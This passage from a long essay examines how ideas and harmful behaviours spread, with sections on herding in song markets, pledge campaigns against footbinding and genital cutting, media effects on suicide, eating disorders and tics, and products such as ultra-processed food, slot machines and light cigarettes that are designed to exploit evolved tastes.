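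### A market for unknown songs

Outside laboratory experiments with a known right answer, we rarely know how good a popular thing is. To deal with this problem, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same market several times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On a website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors in their own "world" had downloaded each song. There were eight of these worlds, which all started with zero downloads and developed separately.

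The downloads of people who saw no numbers give a rough measure of a song's quality. In the worlds where people saw the numbers, hits were bigger and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another. According to Watts, a song among the best five had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five. Salganik and Watts (2009) found much the same with a quite different group of participants.

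In an experiment with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reversed the popularity ranking of songs and showed the false figures to new visitors. Most songs that falsely appeared popular then became popular. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

These results don't fit the cascade model exactly, because visitors could hear a song before choosing it and some people enjoy liking what others like. But they show that popularity can be poor evidence of quality even when nobody is trying to deceive. A mediocre song does little harm, but the same process could determine which of several untested remedies a town comes to trust.

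### When nobody can stop alone

A driver in Britain who is convinced by evidence that driving on the right is better still can't switch by herself, because the best side for her depends on which side everyone else uses. A convention like this becomes harder to change as more people join it, whereas a cascade is as fragile after a million people as after three.

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) uses this idea to explain footbinding and infibulation, the most severe form of female genital cutting, in which the cutter removes tissue and sews the wound nearly shut. He argues that each practice became a requirement for marriage, and that it arose from men's wish to be certain they were the fathers of their wives' children and from a history of female slavery in ancient empires. Once most families demanded it of a bride, parents who loved their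 daughter had a reason to comply.

In *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, the economists Efferson, Vogt and colleagues set out a simple version of this theory before testing it. Families that practice cutting want their sons to marry women who have been cut, and other families want theirs to marry women who have not. Couples meet at random and marry only if their families agree. Suppose a marriage is worth 10 to each family and cutting does damage worth 4.

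| Share of families that follow the practice | A family that follows it expects | A family that doesn't expects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 |
| 0% | – | 10 |

Each family gets 6 if everyone follows the practice and would get 10 if nobody did, but a family that stops alone gets 0. Following the practice is the better choice only while the share of families who follow it is above (b + c)/(2b), where b is the value of a marriage and c is the damage. Here that share is 70 percent, so if slightly more than 30 percent of families stop together, the rest do better by stopping too. A leaflet about the damage would not change parents' choices, because they have already taken it into account.

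A pledge can work with even fewer families if it also covers whom their children marry. Parents who promise not to bind their daughters' feet, and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, can marry their children to one another. They then get 10 immediately, as long as there are enough families for the children to find partners.

### How footbinding ended

China's rulers had tried to discourage footbinding, with little success. The Manchu court considered a ban in 1664 but dropped it, and an emperor condemned the custom in 1838 but did not enforce this. In 1874 a missionary founded the first society against footbinding, and the larger Natural Foot Society followed in 1895. According to Mackie, the custom ended within a generation because of education about the harm, publicity about how badly foreigners thought of it, and associations of parents who made the double pledge. Big Think's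 *How to Change Society* relays his figures for a group of families south of Beijing, in which 99 percent of the women born before 1890 had bound feet and none of those born after 1919 did.

The theory predicts such a sudden collapse, but Mackie's account fits badly with the evidence that footbinding did little for most women's marriage prospects. Many parents apparently had less to fear from stopping than they thought. Mackie partly allows for this with what he calls a belief trap, a belief that people don't dare to test because they would lose too much if it were true. No mother would leave her daughter's feet unbound just to find out whether anyone would marry her. Pledges could still end such a custom, but a few well-known brides with natural feet might have ended it too.

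Evidence from Taiwan suggests that other people's example did matter. According to Taiwan Insight's *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú* (2024), the Japanese colonial government hesitated to ban footbinding because it feared a backlash. Instead, it worked through new girls' schools, where the daughters of the elite were expected to keep their feet natural and doctors regularly checked them.

Changes in women's work also played a part. Cheng, Fan and Wu (2021), in *Sweet Unbinding*, link the end of footbinding in Taiwan to sugarcane growing. In rural China, too, the custom declined around the time girls' handicrafts lost their value. If a household no longer earns much from a girl who sits and spins, it has less reason to bind her feet, whatever the neighbours do. This could explain why a campaign succeeded in the 1900s when earlier criticism had failed.

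### Neighbours who disagree

Mackie recommended the same methods against female genital cutting, and development agencies have spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that lead up to families publicly promising to stop. The practice has no known health benefit and can cause infection, infertility and death in childbirth. In six African countries, a single cohort of 15-year-old girls will lose nearly 130,000 years of life to the resulting complications in pregnancy and childbirth.

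If cutting were a simple convention, nearly all families in a community should cut their daughters, or almost none should. Efferson and colleagues (*Science*, 2015) tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not answer questions about cutting honestly, so the researchers looked for other signs. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. The team photographed the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school, and doctors asked them whether they had been "purified", the local word for being cut.

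Only one community had a cutting rate of 100 percent. Rates in the others were spread between the extremes without any gap, and families who cut their daughters often lived next door to families who didn't. In every community, some adults said they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and some said they wouldn't. A test of unspoken attitudes among 2,260 adults also found a continuous range rather than two camps.

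This rules out the simplest version of the theory, but the researchers stress that it doesn't show that families ignore one another. Suppose 30 percent of families in a village would always cut, 30 percent never would, and 40 percent do whatever most people do. The village could then settle with either 30 or 70 percent of families cutting. If the shares differ from village to village, the rates will be spread out much as they are in Gezira, even though many families follow their neighbours.

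The example also shows that a declaration changes nothing if it recruits only the 30 percent who would never have cut their daughters. Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, gives this warning in the University of Zurich's account of the study, and adds that the remaining families may have private reasons for cutting. Organisers would do better to recruit families who now cut but are wavering.

Families who believe in cutting for its own sake need persuading first. The economist Kudo compared Burkina Faso, which campaigned against cutting, with neighbouring Mali. Among women born before the campaign, rates of cutting were very similar. But people in Burkina Faso, including those who grew up when cutting was still common, are now much more opposed to it than people in Mali. Kudo suspects that this change of mind explains the decline there more than an escape from a trap in which families cut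 because others did.

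## Do suicide, eating disorders and unexplained illness spread by imitation?

Families who cut their daughters usually believe they have a reason to, but people can also pick up harmful behaviour from others without thinking it will do anyone good. In behavioural contagion, seeing or hearing about someone doing something makes others more likely to do it too. Suicide, eating disorders and unexplained illnesses sometimes occur in clusters, as they would if they were contagious, but clusters can also arise without imitation.

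### Why clusters are hard to interpret

When two friends both start smoking, one may have copied the other. Or a shop near their school may have begun selling cigarettes to children. Or they may have become friends because both enjoy taking risks, which also made them more likely to smoke. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. The similarity that led to a friendship can be easy to overlook. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives an example in which two students become friends because both have recently been injured, and the injuries also lead both to gain weight.

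In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed that without strong assumptions, researchers can't separate imitation from unmeasured similarities between friends just by observing who is friends with whom and what they do. Suppose half of a school's pupils are anxious. Each year, 30 percent of the anxious pupils and 10 percent of the others get frequent headaches, and 80 percent of friendships are between two anxious pupils or two calm ones. Nobody affects anybody else. A pupil whose friend had headaches last year has a 23 percent chance of having them this year, compared with 19 percent for a pupil whose friend had none, because the friend's headaches make it more likely that both are anxious. Researchers could correct for anxiety if they measured it, but they would also have to measure every other trait that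 affects both friendships and headaches.

In 2007, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler claimed that obesity spreads among friends. They argued that a shared cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant, should affect both friends alike, but people seemed to follow those they named as friends more than those who named them. Shalizi and Thomas then simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody and found the same kind of asymmetry. Conversely, they showed that a habit that spreads only by imitation can become more common among one sort of person and then look as if it came naturally to them.

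One remedy is to find a comparison person who is just as similar but could not have had the same influence. Felix Elwert and Christakis did this to test whether a wife's death makes her husband more likely to die. They compared the death of a current wife with the death of an ex-wife, whom the man had also chosen, and found that only the current wife's death raised his risk.

Researchers can also avoid this problem by studying news stories, because they know when a story appeared and can compare the same population before and after it.

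### Suicide after front-page news

In 1897, the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that imitation might hasten a few deaths close to the first one but could not affect a whole country's suicide rate. The American sociologist David Phillips tested this in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), using front-page suicide stories from the New York Times between 1947 and 1967. He compared suicides after each story with the average for the same month in the years before and after, to remove the effects of season and any steady trend. Suicides exceeded that average after 26 of 33 stories, which would happen by chance about once in 1,500 times. There were about 58 extra deaths per story on average. He called this the Werther effect, after a novel by Goethe that several authorities banned in the 1770s for fear that readers would imitate its hero's suicide.

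Phillips also tested other explanations. If hard times had caused both the front-page suicide and the ones that followed, suicides should have been rising beforehand, but he found no increase in the month before. If the cause was grief, the deaths of presidents should have had a larger effect, but suicides rose after five such deaths and fell after three. The rise was larger when a New York tabloid kept the story on its front page for more days. After stories that ran only in American papers, suicides rose in the United States but not in Britain. This last comparison is the best evidence against shared circumstances as the cause, although only two of the stories made the front page of the British newspaper he checked.

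*Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended the data to 1977 and again found a rise in suicides, but suggested that the business cycle might explain it, since prominent suicides may be more common in downturns, when other people are also at greater risk. In *Operationalising Memetics*, Marsden reports the further objection that nobody knew whether the people who died had read the stories, because the data were national totals. Marsden still thought Phillips's method could give memetics the evidence it lacked, though Phillips hadn't used the concept of memes.

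*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 14 studies of celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by 13 percent afterwards (margin of error 8 to 18 percent), typically over about four weeks. The rise was 17 percent after the suicides of entertainers and 8 percent after those of other celebrities. For suicide reporting in general, each extra article made almost no difference (0.2 percent, which could easily be chance). Studies that found little or no effect of celebrity suicides seem to be missing from the literature, so the true figure may be below 13 percent. An earlier review of 55 studies found an apparent effect in only 36 percent of them, but it did not consider how good the studies were.

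About 48,000 Americans die by suicide each year, according to *Popular media as a double-edged sword*, or about 4,000 a month. A 13 percent rise for one month would mean about 520 more deaths, which is fewer than two for every million people. Nearly everyone who hears such news is therefore unharmed, and two stories a year with this effect would account for about 2 percent of suicides. Spikes that last a month or two also cannot explain why the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 57 percent between 2007 and 2018. Still, 520 deaths is a terrible number, and Durkheim was probably wrong to think that these people would have died anyway, because most people who survive a suicidal crisis do not later die by suicide.

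The effect is also a problem for Kulveit's claim that a belief can't last if it kills its hosts too quickly. Newspapers and broadcasters spread the example, so it doesn't need a living host. Its spread is probably limited because few of the deaths that follow become national news, rather than because it kills its hosts.

### A disputed television series

In 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a schoolgirl's suicide. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues reported that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 then rose above the forecast level, but only among boys. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, pointed out that rates for young men were already rising steeply. After he removed this trend, suicides among boys were still unusually high in April, the first full month after the release, but they had been just as high in March. Among girls, whom he expected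 to identify more with the main character, he found a small rise that could be due to chance.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that boys could also identify with the character's distress. They repeated their original study's suggestion that heavy advertising for the series might explain the rise in March. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answered that few researchers would expect an advertisement to do as much harm as the series itself. Romer's argument seems stronger. A rise that began before the series came out is weak evidence that the series caused it, even if advertising could account for some of the early deaths.

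The series may also have helped some viewers. A survey found that vulnerable viewers who finished the second season were less suicidal afterwards than people who hadn't watched it, while those who stopped partway did worse. But viewers who were already getting worse may have been more likely to stop. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 studies of the series, found reports of both harm and benefit but could not establish that the series caused either.

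### Stories of coping

Researchers call the protective influence of media the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who loses hope, gets help from others and lives. Sisask and Värnik (2012) noted in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* that far fewer studies had looked for protection than for harm. More have looked for protection since, and some are experiments. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 299 teenagers to watch either a boy who overcomes suicidal thoughts by getting help or an unrelated video. Niederkrotenthaler and others (2022) pooled trials of such stories and found that the stories slightly reduced suicidal thoughts in vulnerable people. The trials were too small to show whether the stories affected deaths.

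In 2017 the rapper Logic released a song about a young man who calls a crisis line and gets through the night, and titled it with the American line's phone number. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated that in the weeks when the song got the most attention, calls to the line rose by about 7 percent and suicides fell by about 5 percent. This suggests that good examples can spread in the same way as bad ones, though the estimate covers only one song and has the usual weaknesses of before-and-after comparisons.

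Many countries also have guidelines that discourage journalists from describing methods, sensationalising a death or reducing it to a single cause. The World Health Organization also advises journalists to say where people can get help, such as the Samaritans in Britain and Ireland (116 123) or the 988 line in the United States and Canada. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* that reports were about a third more likely to leave out the method after guidelines came out. Only three studies counted deaths. Together they found a 3 percent fall, with a margin of error from a 16 percent fall to an 11 percent rise. The largest fall was in Austria, where it was clearest in the regions whose newspapers cooperated most, as we would expect if better reporting saves lives. The guidelines cost so little that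 it would be foolish to wait for proof before using them.

### Television in Fiji

Fijians traditionally admired a robust figure, held frequent feasts and watched for loss of appetite, according to *Validity and reliability of a Fijian translation and adaptation*. *The rise of eating disorders in Asia* says that only one case of an eating disorder had been recorded in Fiji before the mid-1990s. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Anne Becker gave 63 schoolgirls in one province the Eating Attitudes Test, a questionnaire about food-related worries and habits, in 1995, just as television arrived there. Eight scored high enough to suggest a possible disorder. In 1998, 19 of 65 girls did. Many said in interviews that they wanted to look like women on television, and some thought this would help them get a job.

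*Media and Cultural Influences in African-American Girls' Eating Disorder Risk* calls this the closest thing to a causal link between media and disordered eating. The increase is about 16 percentage points, but with so few girls it could plausibly be anything from 3 to 30. The 1998 group consisted of different girls, a high score isn't a diagnosis, and Becker had no similar province without television for comparison. *Adaptation and Evaluation of the Clinical Impairment Assessment* notes that Fiji was also moving from subsistence farming to paid work, and that Fijians had no category of their own for eating disorders. Girls competing for new jobs might have worried about their looks even without television, and some earlier cases may have gone unrecognised.

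In a later survey of 523 schoolgirls, Becker's team found that girls whose friends had more access to television and other media had more symptoms, even after allowing for the girls' own access. This may mean that girls pass the new ideal on to one another. But the pattern could also arise because girls who already worry about their looks become friends, which is the problem Shalizi and Thomas warn about.

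Experiments with online content avoid this problem but measure much milder outcomes. Madison Blackburn and Rachel Hogg (2024) showed young women less than ten minutes of TikTok videos. Those who saw videos glamorising disordered eating became less satisfied with their bodies, and those who saw nature and cooking videos did too, but to a lesser degree. In a 2023 trial, distressed students who cut their social media use to about an hour a day for three weeks felt somewhat better about their appearance. Neither study shows that videos cause a lasting illness. Nearly every girl in a rich country sees such images, but only a few percent develop an eating disorder. Twin studies suggest that genes account for about half of the differences in risk.

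For people who are already ill, the videos may matter more. Scott Griffiths and colleagues (2024) compared the videos TikTok showed to people with and without eating disorders, and found that those who were ill got more than forty times as many harmful videos on the subject. TikTok's software had in effect grouped similar people together and then shown them more to imitate.

### Tics at school and online

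In 2011 and 2012, 18 adolescents and one young adult at a high school in Le Roy, New York, suddenly developed twitches and vocal outbursts. *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* recounts that the state health department called the outbreak mass psychogenic illness, in which real, involuntary symptoms spread through a group without any infection or poison to explain them. Some parents suspected chemicals from an old train crash, but tests found nothing. Experts thought intense media coverage may have made the symptoms worse, and most of the pupils got better after the coverage decreased.

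The Le Roy pupils could all see one another. From spring 2019, young people who had never met began coming to doctors in several countries with similar symptoms (Müller-Vahl and Edwards, 2021, *Mind the Difference Between Primary Tics and Functional Tic-like Behaviors*). Ordinary tics usually start in early childhood with something simple, such as blinking, but these patients suddenly developed elaborate movements and phrases, often in their teens. *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2022) examined 32 German patients, who had nine times as many complex symptoms as simple ones. Some German patients shouted phrases such as "flying sharks", which came from a YouTube channel about Tourette syndrome that started in February 2019.

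*Update on the Pathophysiology and Management of Tics* mentions a 2020 registry of 20 patients, all of whom had watched people with tics online. They might have seen such videos anyway, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many teenagers had watched them. If 60 percent had, the chance that 20 randomly chosen teenagers all had would be about 1 in 27,000, but if 90 percent had, it would be about 1 in 8. Some patients may also have looked up the videos after their symptoms began.

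The pandemic is another possible cause. It can't have started the outbreak, which began a year earlier, but lockdowns may well have enlarged it. Martindale and Mink (2022), in *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors*, argue that both the pandemic's psychological burden and social media played a role. The diagnosis is also uncertain. *Functional tic-like behaviours during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that doctors can find these symptoms hard to tell from ordinary tics, and that one patient may have both. The numbers may also have been modest. *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* reports that early in the pandemic, one group of American specialists saw 60 percent more new patients with functional movement disorders, the wider class of such symptoms. Only 4 of those 45 patients had tic-like behaviours.

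The shared phrases are the best evidence of imitation. Stress or a hidden trait could make two strangers twitch, but is unlikely to make both of them shout about flying sharks. Scholars similarly use shared copying errors to work out which chain letters descend from which. But the phrases show only where the symptoms got their form, not why these viewers fell ill when millions of others didn't.

### A cause of distress, or a form for it?

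The historian Edward Shorter argued in *From Paralysis to Fatigue* (1992) that distressed people unconsciously produce symptoms from a "symptom pool", the set of complaints that doctors and families in their period take seriously. On his account, this is why paralysis was common in the nineteenth century and fatigue in the twentieth. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a related case in *Mad Travelers* (1998). In the 1880s, doctors in Bordeaux wrote about a man who had walked across Europe in a trance. Other Frenchmen then began to do the same, and about twenty years later the diagnosis had largely disappeared. Hacking thought that a diagnosis can change the people it describes, because they learn from it how such a patient behaves.

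In *Crazy Like Us* (2010), the journalist Ethan Watters reported on the work of Sing Lee, a psychiatrist in Hong Kong. In the 1980s, Lee saw a few patients who starved themselves. Most said they felt bloated or had no appetite, and did not mention a fear of being fat. In the mid-1990s, Hong Kong newspapers began to explain anorexia as Western doctors did. Lee then saw many more patients, and most said they were afraid of getting fat. The increase suggests that the new explanation drew in people who would otherwise have suffered in some other way, or not at all, as well as changing what patients said. The increase could also have come from more families recognising the illness and seeking help.

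*Case Report*, a 2026 paper, says social media "supplied" the form of the tics, but describes this explanation as still debated. If the videos did only that, removing them would have replaced some of the tics with headaches, panic attacks or other complaints. If they also caused distress, removing them would have left fewer people ill overall. Researchers could test which is true by following large groups of pupils and recording all their symptoms, but clinics mostly count the patients who come in with tics.

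I think an idea can do harm even if it only changes the form that existing distress takes, because some forms are far more dangerous than others. An anxious girl who gets headaches is likely to recover, whereas anorexia has one of the highest death rates of any mental illness. A news story may not change how much pain a suicidal person is in, but it could lead them to act during a crisis that would probably have passed.

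## What happens when products are built to exploit evolved tastes?

Companies that sell snacks, slot machines and cigarettes try many versions of a product and keep those that people buy or use most. This benefits buyers as long as they can tell what is good for them. But human tastes evolved before any of these products existed, and a company can satisfy a taste without providing the benefit that the taste used to lead to.

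### Giant eggs

In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied which features of an object make an animal respond to it. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's beak to get food. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* recounts that the chicks responded more strongly to a false beak with an enhanced spot than to a realistic one, and that adult birds preferred sitting on a gigantic cube to sitting on an egg. An exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one is called a supernormal stimulus.

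Such a preference can evolve because it does no harm in natural conditions. Suppose larger eggs hatch healthier chicks, and no egg in a gull's nest is ever more than a fifth larger than average. A gull that always prefers the bigger egg does well unless an experimenter offers it a football, which it will prefer to its own eggs. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of fish that live in snail shells, adds that an object may happen to exploit a bias in an animal's senses.

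An exaggerated signal doesn't always work, though. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that when barn swallows heard recordings of cuckoo chicks begging, the parents didn't bring more food, and the males brought less. Biologists had thought these calls were supernormal stimuli that made other birds feed cuckoo chicks more.

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett applied the idea to people in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), arguing that modern life exploits instincts for food, sex and defending territory. The philosophers Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing objected that biologists have since abandoned much of the instinct theory behind Tinbergen's idea. Unlike gulls, people also learn many of their tastes from one another. The term therefore explains little unless we can name the natural cue and show that people respond more when someone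 exaggerates only that cue, and calling television a supernormal form of company does neither.

Chocolate is a better candidate. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* points out that sugar and fat are both rewarding and that producers have fine-tuned their recipes. In experiments, people find foods that combine fat and carbohydrate, such as croissants, more rewarding than foods that get the same number of calories mainly from one of the two, such as cheese or pretzels. Few wild foods contain much of both.

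### How competition removes the benefit

A taste for sweetness once led people to ripe fruit, which supplied vitamins and fibre as well as energy. Suppose two bakers each sell a fruit biscuit for 50p. Each biscuit costs 30p to make, including 10p for nuts and bran that buyers can't taste. One baker leaves these out, spends 4p on extra sugar and butter, and charges 46p. Her biscuit now tastes better, costs less and earns her 22p instead of 20p. The other baker has to do the same or lose customers, even if he would rather sell the healthier biscuit.

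The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that if firms can profit from a weakness in their customers, some firm will, and competitors that hold back will lose business. This depends on customers not noticing that they are worse off. If people felt ill an hour after eating a cheaper biscuit, they would go back to their old baker.

Large firms search for appealing recipes systematically instead of relying on luck. According to the journalist Michael Moss, the food industry consultant Howard Moskowitz developed a new flavour of Dr Pepper by preparing 61 slightly different versions and testing them in nearly 4,000 tastings. He wanted to find the version people liked most, and didn't need to know why they liked it.

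### Five hundred extra calories

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, housed 20 adults at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. The participants spent two weeks eating mostly ultra-processed food (industrial products made largely from extracted ingredients and additives) and two weeks eating none, in random order. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, served far more than anyone needed, and told people to eat as much as they liked. Participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, whereas they lost 0.9 kg on the other diet.

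The participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant, which weakens the idea that irresistible flavours made them overeat. Instead, the ultra-processed food may not have made them feel full soon enough. The team had made up for its lack of fibre by adding fibre to the drinks, so the solid food had nearly twice as many calories per gram as the solid food in the other diet.

*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data on the solid food eaten in a trial of unprocessed and ultra-processed diets. The average unprocessed meal weighed 666 grams and contained 719 calories, while the average ultra-processed meal weighed 424 grams and contained 830. Eating 666 grams of ultra-processed food would have meant taking in about 1,300 calories. People made up for roughly four-fifths of the difference by eating less, but they still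 took in about 110 extra calories per meal. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* also argues, from the same trial, that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals.

Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people ate so much fruit and vegetables on the unprocessed diet partly because they were seeking vitamins and minerals. If so, their tastes still led them to beneficial foods when such foods were available. But this explanation was proposed after the fact, and the trial was designed for another purpose. People may simply like fruit, since they ate 99 percent of the blueberries and only a quarter of the side salad.

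*Bad Health Journalism* reports that the Harvard nutritionist Walter Willett called the 2019 trial "worse than meaningless". That seems too harsh, but two weeks on each diet is short, and people on the ultra-processed diet ate about 26 fewer calories each day than the day before. In the second week, the gap between the diets was still 459 calories.

Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, gave 55 adults in England eight weeks on each diet at home. Both menus followed British guidelines for healthy eating. People lost 2.06 percent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05 percent on ultra-processed food. Before the trial they had eaten just as much ultra-processed food but of poorer quality, so following the guidelines helped even when the food was no less processed. They rated the flavour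 of the minimally processed diet lower, and all ten people who withdrew partway through a diet were on the minimally processed one. Some of the extra weight loss may have come from enjoying the food less.

*Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* notes that such trials have involved about 10 to 55 people and lasted eight weeks at most. They have been too short to show what happens over years.

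### Density, speed or additives?

Hall's second trial separately varied two suspected causes, calories per gram and the share of "hyperpalatable" foods, which combine fat with sugar, fat with salt, or carbohydrate with salt. The composition in the table comes from slides by Hall (2024), and the results from his interview with CSPI, an American consumer group.

| Diet | Calories per gram, without drinks | Calories from hyperpalatable foods | Intake compared with the first diet |
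|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% | – |
| Ultra-processed, both high | 1.95 | 74% | about 1,000 calories a day more |
| Ultra-processed, dense only | 1.90 | 56% | more, though perhaps less than 1,000 |
| Ultra-processed, both low | 1.01 | 55% | no overeating |

The last diet still contained many dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers, so additives are probably not the main reason people overeat. But these results cover only the first half of the participants. BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists 66 people in the trial, which ended in August 2025. That October, Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that his team was still analysing the data.

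Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, argue that people eat more ultra-processed food when its texture lets them eat quickly. They gave 41 Dutch adults two diets that were both about 95 percent ultra-processed, but one was made up of foods that take longer to chew. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slower diet and liked it just as much, although their weight didn't differ. The faster diet also contained more fat, but the team's analysis suggests that speed mattered more. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* reaches a similar conclusion from an 11-day trial. The nutritionist Marion Nestle (2024) describes another trial in which people ate 813 more calories a day on ultra-processed food, which the researchers attributed to less chewing.

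A public–private partnership paid for Forde's trial, and he has received speaking fees from PepsiCo, Mondelez and other food companies. These companies would rather change a product's texture than have governments warn people against a whole class of products. Forde's result still fits well with Hall's, and he co-authored the 2019 trial.

Some researchers look for effects of processing beyond energy density and eating speed. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) matched two diets for energy density and nutrients, fed each to people aged 18 to 25 for two weeks, and then offered them a buffet. SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat* reports that participants as a whole did not eat more after the ultra-processed diet, but those under 22 did. The study had only 27 participants, so that result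 could easily be chance. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin*, describes a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a closely matched one. This suggests that processing itself has some effect on the body, but not that it makes people eat more.

Soft, calorie-dense food therefore seems to be the main cause of overeating, and home cooks can make it too. Companies also have other reasons to sell it. It keeps well, and the ingredients for Hall's ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week, compared with $151 for the unprocessed ones. The trials show that people overeat such food, but they can't show that anyone designed it to make people overeat.

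### Slot machines and light cigarettes

The evidence of intent is better for gambling. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes how slot machine makers worked to increase "time on device". Many of the regular players she met in Las Vegas no longer played to win. They wanted to stay in a trance they called the zone, where their worries disappeared.

In the 1980s, slot machine makers began to use software to choose where the reels stop. Suppose a reel has 22 positions, one with a jackpot symbol. The software picks a number from 1 to 64, with one number assigned to the jackpot symbol and six to each of the blanks beside it. In 64 spins, the jackpot symbol lands on the winning line once on average, and just above or below it 12 times. If all 22 positions were equally likely, there would be two near misses for every hit. With three of the weighted reels,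 the odds of a jackpot look like 1 in 10,648 but are 1 in 262,144.

A near miss is useful to someone learning to throw a spear because it means her aim is improving, but on a slot machine it means nothing. Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the evidence that near misses keep people playing was weak. There is better evidence about machines that let people bet on many lines at once. A player who bets 20p and gets 8p back has lost 12p, but the machine still plays its winning music. Mike Dixon and colleagues found in 2010 that players' skin responded to such losses much as it did to real wins.

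Most people who play slot machines are not seriously harmed. But Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for about 40 percent of spending on the machines, so a maker who designed them only for casual players would give up a lot of money.

The "light" cigarette is a clear case of a cue without the benefit, though nicotine itself isn't a supernormal stimulus, since it acts directly on the brain and most people dislike their first cigarette. Smokers who feared cancer wanted a safer product, so makers put tiny holes in the filter, which diluted the smoke and made testing machines record less tar. Smokers then inhaled more deeply or covered the holes with their fingers, and took in about as much as before. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, an American federal judge, ruled that the companies had known this and had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine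 to keep people addicted.

### Do buyers get what they want?

Many economists would answer that purchases are the best evidence of what people want, an idea known as revealed preference. Someone who buys a ready meal gets a cheap dinner and a free evening, and may reasonably accept some extra weight in return. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that even addicts may take future consequences into account. Their theory predicts that smokers will cut down before a tax rise they know is coming, and there is evidence that they do. But Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2001 that smokers with poor self-control would do the same, so this evidence doesn't show that Becker and Murphy were right.

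People also make choices that conflict with their purchases. About two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit, and fewer than one in ten succeeds in a given year. More than half a million people in Britain have signed up to a scheme that blocks them from gambling websites. In the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account and told them they would lose the money in it if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Eleven percent accepted. Smokers who were offered the account were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test, and the difference lasted at least a year.

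A smoker who only wanted to smoke would have no reason to sign such a contract, but 89 percent of those offered it refused. Some may have been happy to smoke, while others may have expected to quit without help or to fail and lose their money. A smoker's judgment is also not obviously better on Monday, when she signs the contract, than on Friday, when she wants a cigarette. By this report's standard for preferences, Monday's choice counts for more if she knows what smoking does and has tried to stop, because the product partly causes Friday's choice.

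Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky (2019) tried to measure the size of such mistakes. They estimated that Americans would buy 31 to 37 percent fewer sugary drinks if they knew as much as dietitians and had perfect self-control. This is a large error, but it implies that people do want about two-thirds of the sugary drinks they buy.

### Selection with a designer

Moskowitz knew what he was selecting for, whereas nobody designed the idea of the witches' sabbat to cause large hunts. Distillers and card sharps also studied their customers, so deliberate design isn't new to culture. But firms can now compare dozens of versions of a product before it goes on sale, and the companies behind attention-holding feeds can test versions on millions of users. A harmful feature that might once have taken generations to become common can now become common in months.

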